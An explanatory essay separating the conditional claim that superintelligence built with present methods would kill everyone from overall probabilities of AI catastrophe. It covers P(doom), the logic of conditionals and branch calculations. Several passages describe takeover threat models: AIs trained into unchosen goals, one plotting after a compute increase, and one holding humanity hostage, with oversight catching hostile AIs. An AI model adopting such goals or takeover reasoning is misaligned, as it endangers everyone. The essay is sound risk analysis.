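# Conditional and Overall Probabilities of AI Catastrophe

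## Two claims about AI catastrophe

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Some researchers who study the dangers of AI hold that if anyone builds superintelligence the way companies build AI today, we will almost certainly die. This claim is conditional, though many people hear it as a forecast that we will almost certainly die. A person can accept the claim and reject the forecast, because it may be that nobody builds superintelligence, or that somebody builds it much later and by other means.

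Suppose a mechanic inspecting an airliner finds a crack running most of the way through a wing. The claim "if this plane takes off, it will crash" is then close to certain, but "this plane will crash" is very unlikely, because the mechanic is about to ground it. The low chance of a crash comes from the inspection and the mechanic's response, so it is not evidence that the wing is sound.

The *conditional claim* is the warning that catastrophe will almost certainly follow if someone builds superintelligence with present methods. An *overall estimate* is a probability of AI catastrophe that covers every possible future, including those in which no one builds superintelligence. "Almost certainly" and "near-certainty" mean a probability of about 95% or more.

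### The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known statement of the conditional claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively a co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) states that every person on Earth will die if any company or group in the world builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and relying on anything close to "the present understanding of AI". Yudkowsky and Soares add that they do not mean this as hyperbole.

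The title omits both qualifiers. It keeps the "if", so it is still a conditional, but a much stronger one. Taken alone, it means that superintelligence would kill everyone however people build it and however well they understand it by then. *Book Review*, a long review on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, restores the qualifiers. It reads the title as applying "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques", and stresses that "everyone dies" is literal. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares also began the answer with both qualifiers, modern methods and the current "understanding or lack of understanding". Another LessWrong post, *The title is reasonable*, defends the book's authors against the charge of exaggeration on the ground that their writing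 over many years shows they believe the title literally. That seems right as a defense of their honesty, but it doesn't help a reader who has seen only the cover and wants to know which conditions apply.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the default outcome lethal but the situation "not hopeless", because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent its creation. They therefore do not claim that catastrophe is nearly certain whatever people do. They want a worldwide ban, which they would have little reason to campaign for if they thought the disaster unavoidable. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, compares the ban to the enforcement of nuclear nonproliferation treaties. It also lists the book's explicit premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect,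 and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. These premises concern what happens once somebody builds a superintelligence and do not give the probability that somebody will. Lawfare's reviewer also says the book's real focus is what might happen if engineers succeed, although the review goes through reasons to think that they could.

Some readers merge the two claims. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says the authors believe that AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that these machines will inevitably kill everyone. The claim about killing is close to their argument without its qualifiers, but the claim that such machines are inevitable contradicts their statement that people can still prevent them. The reviewer's mistake is partly understandable, because the book recalls MIRI's early message that superintelligent AI "will predictably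 be developed at some point", as quoted in *Book Review*, and some critics say the book itself slides between a qualified and an unqualified thesis. But even this prediction gives no date or method, so it allows for the possibility that the builders will know far more than today's do.

The reviewer for The Argument treated the two claims separately. When the book was new, the reviewer guessed that the leading companies' projects would produce AIs with superhuman ability in some respects but far from general superintelligence. The review describes this position as accepting the book's title while betting that no one would successfully build what it warns of. The lower overall estimate comes from doubts about the technology rather than from an expected treaty or ban. The reviewer still thought it outrageous that companies were even trying to build it.

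### Superintelligence, present methods and catastrophe

In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is "much smarter" than the most gifted people in nearly every area, from social skills and general wisdom to scientific creativity. LessWrong still gives this definition in its entry on the subject. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in the online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group*, similarly defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions require breadth, so an AI that proves theorems no mathematician can prove, but negotiates or runs a factory worse than a competent person, is not a superintelligence under either.

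The word "superintelligence" also does not imply unlimited powers. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), gives the example of counting the hydrogen atoms in the Sun. A superintelligence may get the number wrong, but no human should be able to predict that its guess will be 10% too low, because it would already have taken into account whatever reason the human had for thinking so.

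*Present methods* means the current techniques for making AI and the current understanding of it. Engineers set up a neural network, a large mathematical function with hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, and then run a training procedure that changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs score well. They do not write out the AI's behavior rule by rule, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the result as "grown" rather than "crafted". Researchers can print out every weight and still not understand how the network as a whole works. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think the companies' work is closer to alchemy than to science. A *change of method* would mean building superintelligence with substantially different techniques or a substantially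 better understanding, and the conditional claim does not cover that case.

Pessimists expect trained systems to acquire aims that nobody chose, because training scores only what a network does. It reinforces whatever internal machinery produced a good score, and quite different aims can produce the same score while the system has few options. A network trained to please its users might end up with a drive toward some feature of happy replies. Later, with more ability, it might find things that satisfy the drive better than any real user does. A common comparison is with human evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar that led them to ripe fruit and now leads us to ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that bring them into conflict with us. The AI need not hate anyone. As The Argument's reviewer explains the idea, people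 could die because the AI had another use for the oxygen in the atmosphere, or because its operations gave off too much heat.

*Catastrophe* means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control to AI. The second could happen without the first, since people might go on living in a world they no longer govern. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis sentence is about extinction, while AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* points out that preventing extinction may take different measures from preventing disempowerment, and that a person should start with different probabilities for the two. Any probability of "catastrophe" therefore depends on which outcome the person estimating it had in mind.

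### Probability as degree of belief

The probabilities in this debate are degrees of belief, because nobody can work out the chance of AI catastrophe by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. *What is "p(doom)"?*, a short introductory explainer, notes that a person who says 20% does not mean that doom has occurred in a fifth of comparable cases. One way to interpret the figure is that the person is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls and 80 white ones. Two reasonable people may give different figures, but each person's figures have to follow the ordinary rules of probability.

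A conditional probability is a degree of belief in one thing on the supposition that another is true. Let B stand for "someone builds superintelligence with present methods" and D for "an AI catastrophe happens". The probability of D given B, written P(D | B), is

P(D | B) = P(D and B) / P(B),

provided that P(B) is greater than zero. In words: set aside every future in which B is false, and ask in what share of the remaining futures D is true.

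In an invented example, someone considers 1,000 futures equally likely. In 400 of them, a company or government builds superintelligence with present methods, and catastrophe follows in 380 of those 400. P(D | B) is then 380/400, or 95%, which is near-certainty. If the other 600 futures contain no AI catastrophe, P(D) is only 380/1,000, or 38%. If the person then becomes much more hopeful about an international ban, they might think that building happens in just 40 futures, with catastrophe in 38 of them and none in the rest. The conditional probability is still 95%, but the overall probability drops to 3.8%.

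Two people can both put the overall probability of catastrophe at 38% and still disagree sharply about how dangerous superintelligence is. Someone who expects superintelligence in all 1,000 futures and catastrophe in 380 of them also reaches 38% overall, but their conditional probability is 38% rather than 95%.

### The term "P(doom)"

The popular name for such a bare figure is *P(doom)*, where P stands for probability. A person's P(doom) is, informally, the probability they assign to AI catastrophe, and people often state it without conditions, a time limit or a definition of doom.

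The earliest known user of the term p(doom) was a skeptic, the programmer Tim Tyler. In a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that frightening people was good marketing. That comment was about predictions of the end of the world in general. Tyler used the term again in 2010, this time about AI, in an argument over the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known. Tyler advised anyone interested in p(DOOM) to be wary of consulting an organization that raises money by promising to prevent doom. Other users of the forum voted the comment down. How the phrase spread from there is unclear, but by late 2021 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah was using it in published discussions with MIRI's staff.

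Concern about AI catastrophe reached a wider public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and soon afterward Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, began to warn of the dangers. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. The statement contains no probability, but Eisikovits (2023) wrote in July, in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, that executives and safety researchers had been offering P(doom) predictions for some months.

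Writers define P(doom) differently. In the original 2023 publication of Eisikovits's essay, The Conversation's *AI is an existential threat*, it is the probability that AI brings about "a large-scale catastrophe". That December, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* defined it more narrowly, as a person's opinion on the probability of AI destroying humanity. The word "doom" also suggests a fate that no one can escape. *What is "p(doom)"?* clarifies that the figure is the probability that a catastrophe happens, so a person who gives 20% is not saying there is a 20% chance that all efforts are useless. Estimates often leave out their conditions too. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of researchers' figures that supplements Yudkowsky and Soares's book online, one contributor gives an even chance over "an undefined time period".

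In September 2026 these numbers reached people who had never heard of the debate, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, resigned in a post that spread widely online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher. Readers who saw those odds in a headline could not tell whether they were the odds of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, or the overall odds, which include the chance that nobody does.

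### Pessimists and moderates

In this report, *pessimists* are people who are nearly certain that the conditional claim is true, as Yudkowsky and Soares are. *Moderates* think catastrophe is a serious risk but far from certain, even if someone builds superintelligence. They include Will MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote *What We Owe the Future*, and Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organization Redwood Research. People who think the danger is imaginary belong to neither group.

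The labels are based on people's conditional probabilities, not their overall estimates. A pessimist who expects governments to agree on a ban may therefore think catastrophe less likely overall than a moderate who expects superintelligence within a few years.

The Argument's reviewer, who calls the moderate camp "centrists", compares the ill feeling between the two sides to that between progressive and centrist Democrats in the United States. The moderates hope to prevent disaster with better tools for understanding, monitoring and designing AI systems, and would support regulation if further study confirmed the worst fears. Yudkowsky thinks they are playing the part of sensible people while ignoring the size of the threat. The reviewer illustrates his position with an aircraft: anyone who thinks a plane has a 50% chance of crashing after takeoff should ground it first and call in the engineers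 afterward. That 50% is also a conditional probability, and it is far below near-certainty. By this reasoning, a moderate who put the danger of superintelligence at 50% would already have reason to support a halt.

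## What exactly the conditional claim says

The "if" part takes up most of Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis sentence. It specifies who builds what, using which techniques and with how much understanding. The warning applies only if all of these conditions hold.

The sentence contains no probability, as Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, stresses in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a philosophy blogger who had called the book overconfident. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made an error, because nobody should become that sure of a controversial matter from one short introduction. The pessimists' near-certainty comes from years of looking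 for solutions and finding none. Readers cannot inspect that experience, so it is more important for them to know exactly what the pessimists are certain of.

### "Anyone builds"

The full wording, which Lawfare quotes, is "any company or group, anywhere on the planet". The builder's nationality, motives and safety budget make no difference, so the claim covers even a conscientious developer who uses present methods. In the book's fictional story of an AI takeover, Yudkowsky and Soares generally try to portray the company as very responsible, though Shlegeris thinks, in his review *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, that they leave out precautions such a company should take.

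"Builds" refers to a finished system, so a failed attempt or a weaker AI does not meet the condition. A company does not have to release the system, however. In the book's story, the AI starts plotting when the company sharply increases the computing power it runs on, so a finished superintelligence kept in the company's own data center would already meet the condition.

A harder case is one in which two developers build superintelligence, one with a new, safe method and the other with present methods. The second developer meets the condition, so the claim, read literally, implies that everyone dies, even though the first developer's friendly superintelligence might protect us. That conclusion requires the further premise that attack beats defense. Harms suggests that even if the vast majority of superintelligences were on our side, a single power-hungry one could hold humanity hostage with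 a weapon able to kill all organic life, such as self-replicating machines whose waste heat cooks the Earth. But Harms says only that this "may be the case", which is far short of near-certainty. The claim is easier to defend if it concerns the first superintelligence, because no friendly one would yet exist to protect us.

A commenter under Shlegeris's review considers the same case from the developer's side, arguing that someone with a promising safety plan has good reason to reject the book's thesis if every developer will follow the plan. If even one company will ignore it, the plan may not count against the thesis, the commenter argues, because the thesis is about the default path and "anyone" includes that company.

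### How far above human level

Bostrom's definition requires an AI to be "much smarter" than the best people, so it excludes one that is only slightly better. The looser definition, which requires only that the AI outperform humans, includes it. The choice of definition matters a good deal. In a footnote to the review, Shlegeris complains that Yudkowsky and Soares reason about arbitrarily intelligent systems when they should reason about ones that only just qualify. He thinks their arguments that AIs will learn goals badly at odds with ours and conspire against us are much stronger for an AI vastly beyond us than for a barely superhuman one.

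Shlegeris also doubts that a takeover would necessarily kill everyone, and expects a takeover by a weaker AI to be deadlier. An AI barely able to take over might have to kill people to get their resources, even if it would otherwise spare them, while a vastly superior one could leave them alive. Counting weaker AIs as superintelligent therefore lowers the probability of a takeover given superintelligence, but raises the expected share of people killed if one happens.

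A pessimist can answer that a slightly superhuman AI would not stay only slightly superhuman. Another commenter under the review argues that once AIs automate their own development, at perhaps a thousand times human speed, we will soon face systems far more capable than us, which are extremely unlikely to share our aims. But the same commenter thinks one of the first things roughly human-level AIs would do is coordinate to stop anyone from building a much smarter system. The step from slightly to vastly superhuman depends on what people and AIs do in between, so near-certainty about the outcome requires near-certainty about that step. It seems better to apply the conditional claim to systems well above human level and to treat weaker ones separately. Shlegeris sees substantial danger from weaker systems too, partly because people might hand over control to them, and an overall estimate has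 to include that danger even though the conditional claim doesn't cover it.

### "Anything remotely like current techniques"

The leading AI systems of recent years are large language models (LLMs), networks that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, reason and carry out tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning also applies to superintelligence built in other ways. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on their website, they explain that they wrote the book to warn about superintelligence and discuss LLMs because that is the approach now working. They aren't sure that LLMs are the shortest path to superintelligence, and they expect the field to keep inventing new designs when the old ones stall.

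Other pessimists expect AI designs to change but are not reassured by this. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that superintelligence will come from a new paradigm that needs frighteningly little computing power to train. Byrnes guesses that taking this paradigm from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent might require between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Byrnes also thinks public campaigns against LLMs may help researchers who are trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful, because those researchers have begun to adopt the same message. Harms thinks several paradigm shifts may lie between today's AI and superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues only that a new paradigm might not take long to arrive.

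The pessimists' comparison with human evolution is the best guide to which techniques the phrase "anything remotely like" covers. Soares explains in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that the comparison rests on a similarity between natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, because both climb toward a higher score in small steps. If human evolution is good evidence about gradient descent, the argument must apply to any process that keeps whatever scores well and produces something nobody can read. An LLM and its successor will probably resemble each other far more than either resembles evolution. The claim would not cover a program whose designers wrote its goals line by line, or a digital copy of a human brain.

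This broad scope makes the pessimists' near-certainty harder to justify, because the further a future system is from today's, the less we can learn about it from today's systems. Defenders of the claim could also cheat. If somebody built a superintelligence and it turned out to be harmless, they could always say that the techniques must have been different after all. The remedy is to fix the test in advance by asking whether the builders of any proposed system selected it by its performance, and whether they knew how to choose its aims.

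### Present understanding

In the second qualifier, "present" refers to a level of knowledge, so the claim covers a superintelligence built in 2045 if the field has learned nothing important by then. That is quite possible, since AI can improve while its developers still don't understand it. According to the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, past progress "hasn't required much understanding of intelligence". On the podcast, Soares added that building it "anytime soon" would be a death sentence. The book's sentence doesn't include "anytime soon", but the phrase is consistent with it, because understanding is less likely to change much in a short time.

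Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, had already described the knowledge that would make the difference. Yudkowsky wrote that none of the problems on the list is impossible to solve in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, Yudkowsky thought we could probably build a superintelligence with safe aims in six months. Yudkowsky compared such ideas to the switch from sigmoid to ReLU activations, two formulas for how strongly each unit in a network responds to its inputs. ReLU is much simpler and made deep networks easier to train, but researchers spent years using sigmoid. If the comparison is apt, a safe superintelligence might look quite similar to today's networks, and we would need to learn which few things to change. The qualifier about understanding would then matter more than the one about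 techniques.

In a more hopeful version of the 2045 case, AIs have done what would have taken human researchers decades of work on alignment, and a company then trains a superintelligence by something like gradient descent. Whether the conditional claim covers this case depends on what the research achieved, not on how many hours went into it. If the AIs produced many papers and nobody could tell which were right, the company would still be working with something like the present understanding, and the claim would apply. If they produced the equivalent of Yudkowsky's textbook, the claim would not cover the result. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that we have "a real shot" at getting AIs to do such work safely at or above the level of top human experts, but finds failure plausible too. He hopes to begin with the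 more experimental research and use its results to automate the conceptual kind safely. A commenter under Shlegeris's review compares hopes for a quick version of this program to getting from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. The commenter doubts that the knowledge will arrive in time, which leaves open what would happen if it did.

Researchers' understanding of a network should exempt it from the claim only if they know how to choose its aims. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, a critique of plans to have AIs do the alignment research, repeats a warning from the book's eleventh chapter that people who can see that an AI is plotting to take over may still be unable to build one that isn't. A company might be able to read every thought in its network and find hostile ones each time it trains a new version. The wording of the thesis sentence excludes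 this company, because its understanding is nothing like today's. But the reasoning behind the claim still applies, because the company cannot choose its system's aims.

Even a company that passes the test might not be safe. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published in May 2026, Yudkowsky recalls the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced. Yudkowsky concludes that knowledge helps a great deal with a first attempt but does not remove the risk, and that a failed superintelligence, unlike a failed probe, would leave nobody to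 try again. This warning is separate from the conditional claim and weaker. It applies to builders who know what they are doing, and it supports serious worry about them but does not by itself justify a probability near 95%.

### Three ways to read "if"

Even with the scope settled, someone who is 95% sure that everyone dies if anyone builds it could mean several things. Philosophers have argued for decades about what sentences of this form mean, and the main interpretations have different probabilities. As before, B stands for "someone builds superintelligence with present methods" and D for "an AI catastrophe happens".

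The simplest candidate is the conditional probability P(D | B). The philosopher Ernest Adams proposed in the 1960s that our confidence in an ordinary "if" sentence just is the probability of its second part given its first. It works like a bet that lapses if the condition fails. Someone who bets on catastrophe if B wins when B and D both happen, loses when B happens without D, and gets the stake back when nobody builds anything. (Collecting the winnings would be difficult.)

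It is tempting to go a step further and treat the whole "if" sentence as a statement that is either true or false, with a 95% chance of being true. David Lewis proved in 1976 that this cannot work in general. Suppose there were a statement C whose probability always equaled P(D | B), whatever else we learned. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(C) = P(C | D) × P(D) + P(C | not D) × P(not D).

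Once we have learned that D is true, D is certain whether or not we also suppose B, so P(C | D) must be 1. By the same reasoning, P(C | not D) must be 0. The equation then reduces to P(C) = P(D), so P(D | B) would have to equal P(D). But in the earlier example of 1,000 futures, those probabilities were 95% and 38%. Philosophers call Lewis's theorem a triviality result because only trivial patterns of belief could satisfy the assumption. In practice, if nobody ever builds superintelligence, we should not expect to discover whether the pessimists' 95% "came true".

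Logic textbooks use a different "if", the material conditional. On this reading the claim is "nobody builds it, or everyone dies", and it counts as true in every future where nobody builds anything. Its probability is

1 − P(B) × (1 − P(D | B)).

Suppose a moderate puts P(D | B) at 60% and thinks building is as likely as not. The material conditional, "nobody builds it, or everyone dies", then has a probability of 80%. If a treaty makes building very unlikely, say 5%, that probability rises to 98%, although the moderate is no more afraid of superintelligence than before. The same moderate must also give 97% to "nobody builds it, or everyone survives". The material conditional is useless as a warning because it grows more probable as the danger recedes and can be nearly certain at the same time as its apparent opposite. Nobody in the debate means the conditional claim this way, but people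 adopt that reading by mistake when they infer from a low chance of building that the claim is safe to accept.

The remaining candidate concerns what would happen if somebody brought B about. Two sentences show how this differs from conditional probability. "If a company secretly built a superintelligence last year, it didn't kill us" is certain, because we are still here. But any pessimist would reject "If a company had built a superintelligence last year, it wouldn't have killed us." Adams made the same point with sentences about who shot President Kennedy.

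Robert Stalnaker gave the classic account of such conditionals in 1968. On his account, D would follow from B if D is true in the possible world that is most like ours except that B is true there. To apply this to probabilities, we move the probability of each future in which nobody builds to the most similar future in which somebody does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later developed a related method for causal models. In his notation, P(D | do(B)) is the probability of D under an intervention, in which something from outside makes B true without changing the circumstances that normally influence whether B happens.

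### Conditioning and intervening

Learning that somebody built a superintelligence would give us evidence about the kind of world we live in, but supposing that an intervention produced one would not. The probability of catastrophe can therefore differ between the two calculations.

In an invented example, the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and we don't know which. A careless world has fierce competition and weak regulation. It builds superintelligence with a probability of 90%, and if it does, catastrophe follows with a probability of 90%. A careful world builds with a probability of only 30%, and catastrophe then follows with a probability of 40%. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 500 are careless, of which 450 build and 405 end in catastrophe. The other 500 are careful, of which 150 build and 60 end in catastrophe. Conditioning on B means looking only at the 600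 futures in which somebody builds:

P(D | B) = (405 + 60) / (450 + 150) = 465/600 = 77.5%.

Three quarters of those 600 futures are careless, although the careless and careful worlds started out equal. Intervening keeps them equal. It makes all 1,000 futures build, so catastrophe follows in 90% of the 500 careless ones and 40% of the 500 careful ones:

P(D | do(B)) = (450 + 200) / 1,000 = 65%.

The conditional probability can also be lower than the overall one. If a strict licensing authority let companies build superintelligence only after they had shown that they knew how to choose an AI's aims, news that a company had built it would be reassuring. The pessimists' qualifiers exclude most such cases, because a company with that knowledge would no longer be using present methods.

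The gap can also be large enough that only one of the two probabilities is close to certainty. Suppose instead that catastrophe follows in 98% of the careless worlds that build, and that careful worlds build with a probability of only 1%. Conditioning then gives about 97%, because nearly everyone who builds is careless, while intervening gives 69%. A person with these beliefs could honestly say that catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, while also believing that a careful world would have a better-than-even chance of surviving superintelligence.

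Yudkowsky and Soares could not accept that combination. They argue that training gives an AI aims nobody chose and that a superintelligence with such aims kills us, so their claim is about what building causes. They want a ban because they think it would prevent those effects. If building were only a sign of a careless world, the natural remedy would be more care. Their argument therefore depends on the intervention reading, and because they say "anyone", it requires a probability near certainty for careful builders as well as careless ones. If they are right about that, the distinction makes little difference to their figure, because when catastrophe has a probability of at least 95% in every kind of world that builds, conditioning and intervening both give at least 95%. Moderates, who think that care can lower the risk a lot, have to say which of the two probabilities they are reporting.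 An overall estimate uses P(D | B), multiplied by the probability of building.

A developer deciding whether to build also needs to consider an intervention, starting from everything it already knows. If it knows that its world is careful, the relevant risk in the first example is 40%, and both 77.5% and 65% are too high. Companies are likely to overestimate how careful their world is. Pressure to hurry because of a rival is evidence of a careless world, and a developer who feels it should take it into account before estimating the effect of building.

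The developer must then compare building with holding back. Suppose that a rival has a 50% chance of building, with a 90% chance of catastrophe if it does. Holding back leaves a 45% risk. If the developer builds at a risk of 40%, and success would stop the rival, the total risk is 40%, so building is slightly safer. If success would not stop the rival, and the two risks are independent, the total rises to 67%. The excuse that someone else will build it anyway therefore depends on success stopping the rival and on the careful developer's own risk being as low as 40%. At the 95% risk that the conditional claim implies, building would more than double the danger even if success were sure to stop the rival.

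## From the conditional claim to an overall estimate

The conditional claim gives only the risk if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. An overall estimate also needs the chance that somebody does so and the risk if nobody does. It needs an end date too, because without one, "nobody builds superintelligence" would mean that nobody ever does, and few people have a considered opinion about the very distant future.

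### Three branches

Choose a date, say the end of 2070, and sort the possible futures by the first superintelligence that anyone builds before then:

- B: the first superintelligence comes from present methods.
- C: the first superintelligence comes after a change of method.
- N: nobody builds superintelligence by the date.

Every future falls into exactly one branch, so P(B) + P(C) + P(N) = 1. In the earlier examples, B covered any superintelligence built with present methods. Here it is slightly narrower, so that a future in which developers use both kinds of method isn't counted twice. D still stands for an AI catastrophe, including one that happens after the date if the AI responsible existed by then. If D excluded these later catastrophes, a superintelligence finished a week before the date would look safe even if it caused a catastrophe afterward.

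The law of total probability then gives

P(D) = P(B) × P(D | B) + P(C) × P(D | C) + P(N) × P(D | N).

P(B), P(C) and P(N) are the probabilities of the branches, and P(D | B), P(D | C) and P(D | N) are the probabilities of catastrophe within them. Multiplying a branch's probability by the probability of catastrophe within it gives the probability that the branch occurs and ends in catastrophe. Because the branches don't overlap, the three products add up to the overall probability. The conditional claim is only that P(D | B) is at least 95%.

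A future falls in N if a halt is still in force at the date, or if a treaty or technical obstacle causes a delay that lasts past it. A shorter delay changes the branch only if researchers use the time to find better methods, which moves the future from B to C. N still carries some risk, because people could lose control to AIs weaker than superintelligence.

### A pessimist and a moderate

Here are two invented people who have filled in all six numbers.

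| Branch | Pessimist's weight × risk | Result | Moderate's weight × risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: present methods | 50% × 95% | 47.5% | 60% × 30% | 18% |
| C: change of method | 20% × 40% | 8% | 20% × 15% | 3% |
| N: no superintelligence | 30% × 2% | 0.6% | 20% × 2% | 0.4% |
| Overall | | 56% | | 21% |

The pessimist is nearly certain that superintelligence built with present methods would be catastrophic, but puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 56%. Someone who heard only the overall estimate would probably take the pessimist for a moderate.

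The moderate thinks superintelligence by present methods is more likely than the pessimist does. If the two exchanged weights but kept their own risk estimates, the pessimist's overall estimate would rise to 65% and the moderate's would fall to 19%. Nearly all of the gap between 56% and 21% therefore comes from their views on how dangerous superintelligence is. A gap like this could easily have come from their views on how likely superintelligence is instead, and we can't determine which from the two overall figures alone.

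The risks within the branches also determine how much a person should care about political news. If a treaty moves ten percentage points of probability from B to N, the pessimist's overall estimate drops by 9.3 points and the moderate's by 2.8.

The overall estimate also depends on the date, even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Suppose the pessimist's numbers were for 2050, and for 2100 the same person lowers the weight of N from 30% to 10% and adds those 20 percentage points to C. The overall estimate rises from 56% to 64%.

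### How much room near-certainty leaves

Some people are nearly certain of catastrophe overall. The formula shows what else they have to believe. Assume for now that C and N are perfectly safe, so that the last two products are zero. Then P(D) = P(B) × P(D | B), and

P(B) = P(D) / P(D | B).

Someone with an overall estimate of 95% and a conditional risk of 98% must put P(B) at 0.95/0.98, or about 97%. That leaves about 3% for all halts, delays past the date and changes of method combined. A conditional risk of 95% would leave 0%, and even a conditional risk of 100% would leave only 5%.

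The other branches may not be safe, of course. If their average risk is s, the room for them is

(P(D | B) − P(D)) / (P(D | B) − s).

With the same overall estimate of 95% and conditional estimate of 98%, an average risk of 40% in the other branches raises their maximum combined probability from 3% to about 5%. An average risk of 80% raises it to about 17%. So a person can be nearly certain of catastrophe overall and still expect a fair chance of a change of method, but only if they think the new methods would be almost as deadly as the old ones. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a lasting halt, because almost everyone thinks a world without superintelligence is much safer from AI.

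Near-certainty about catastrophe overall therefore requires near-certainty that governments won't stop the work, that no obstacle will delay it for long enough, and that researchers won't learn to do it safely first. The argument that training gives AIs aims nobody chose may be a good reason to believe P(D | B) is high, but it isn't evidence about whether governments will agree to a treaty. According to Harms, the greatest hope of the pessimists at MIRI is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. A pessimist who gives such a ban even a 10% chance of working cannot put the overall probability of catastrophe much above 90%.

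### The plateaus in *AI Survival Stories*

Published estimates rarely use these three branches, but many break the problem into steps, so we can separate the steps about whether powerful AI is built from those about whether it is dangerous. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then lists four ways for humanity to survive. In a *technical plateau*, the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Under *alignment*, powerful AIs exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy us. Under *oversight*, some powerful AIs have goals that do give them a reason to destroy us, but we reliably detect and disable them.

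Either plateau makes the "if" part of the conditional claim false, while alignment and oversight leave it true but prevent the catastrophe, so the claim itself is wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, because humanity dies only if the danger passes through a hole in every slice. They estimate the chance that a technical plateau fails, then the chance that a cultural plateau fails given that the technical one has, and so on for alignment and oversight, and multiply the four. They illustrate this with five invented characters who have different opinions. The figures for alignment and oversight already assume that both plateaus have failed, so we can get each character's conditional risk by multiplying just those two.

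| Character | Chance of success: technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment, oversight | Destruction overall | Destruction if neither plateau occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 81% |

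The moderate optimist's overall estimate that AI will destroy humanity is 6%, but it roughly quadruples, to one in four, on the assumption that AI becomes extremely powerful. The cultural plateau fan's overall estimate is 48% and the pessimist's is 66%, a gap of 18 points. If we assume that no plateau occurs, the gap shrinks to nine points.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though they mistakenly describe this as a ratio between chances of survival. Leaving out the plateaus reduces the ratio to 81, so the other factor of 81 comes from disagreement about whether the dangerous systems will ever exist. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance, and they put the resulting risk between about 24% and 81%. The lower figure looks like a slip, since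 0.75⁴ is about 32%. Without the plateaus, the range is 56% to 90%.

None of these characters, including the pessimist, is nearly certain of the conditional claim. For the probability of catastrophe to reach 95% if neither plateau occurs, alignment and oversight would each need about a 97.5% chance of failing. Someone who believed that and still gave each plateau a 10% chance would put the overall probability at 77%.

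Cappelen and colleagues also apply the calculation to an optimist who thinks we have an 80% chance of surviving through one of the plateaus. To keep the overall risk below 5%, this person must still believe that alignment or oversight would work in more than 75% of the remaining cases, because 20% × 25% is 5%.

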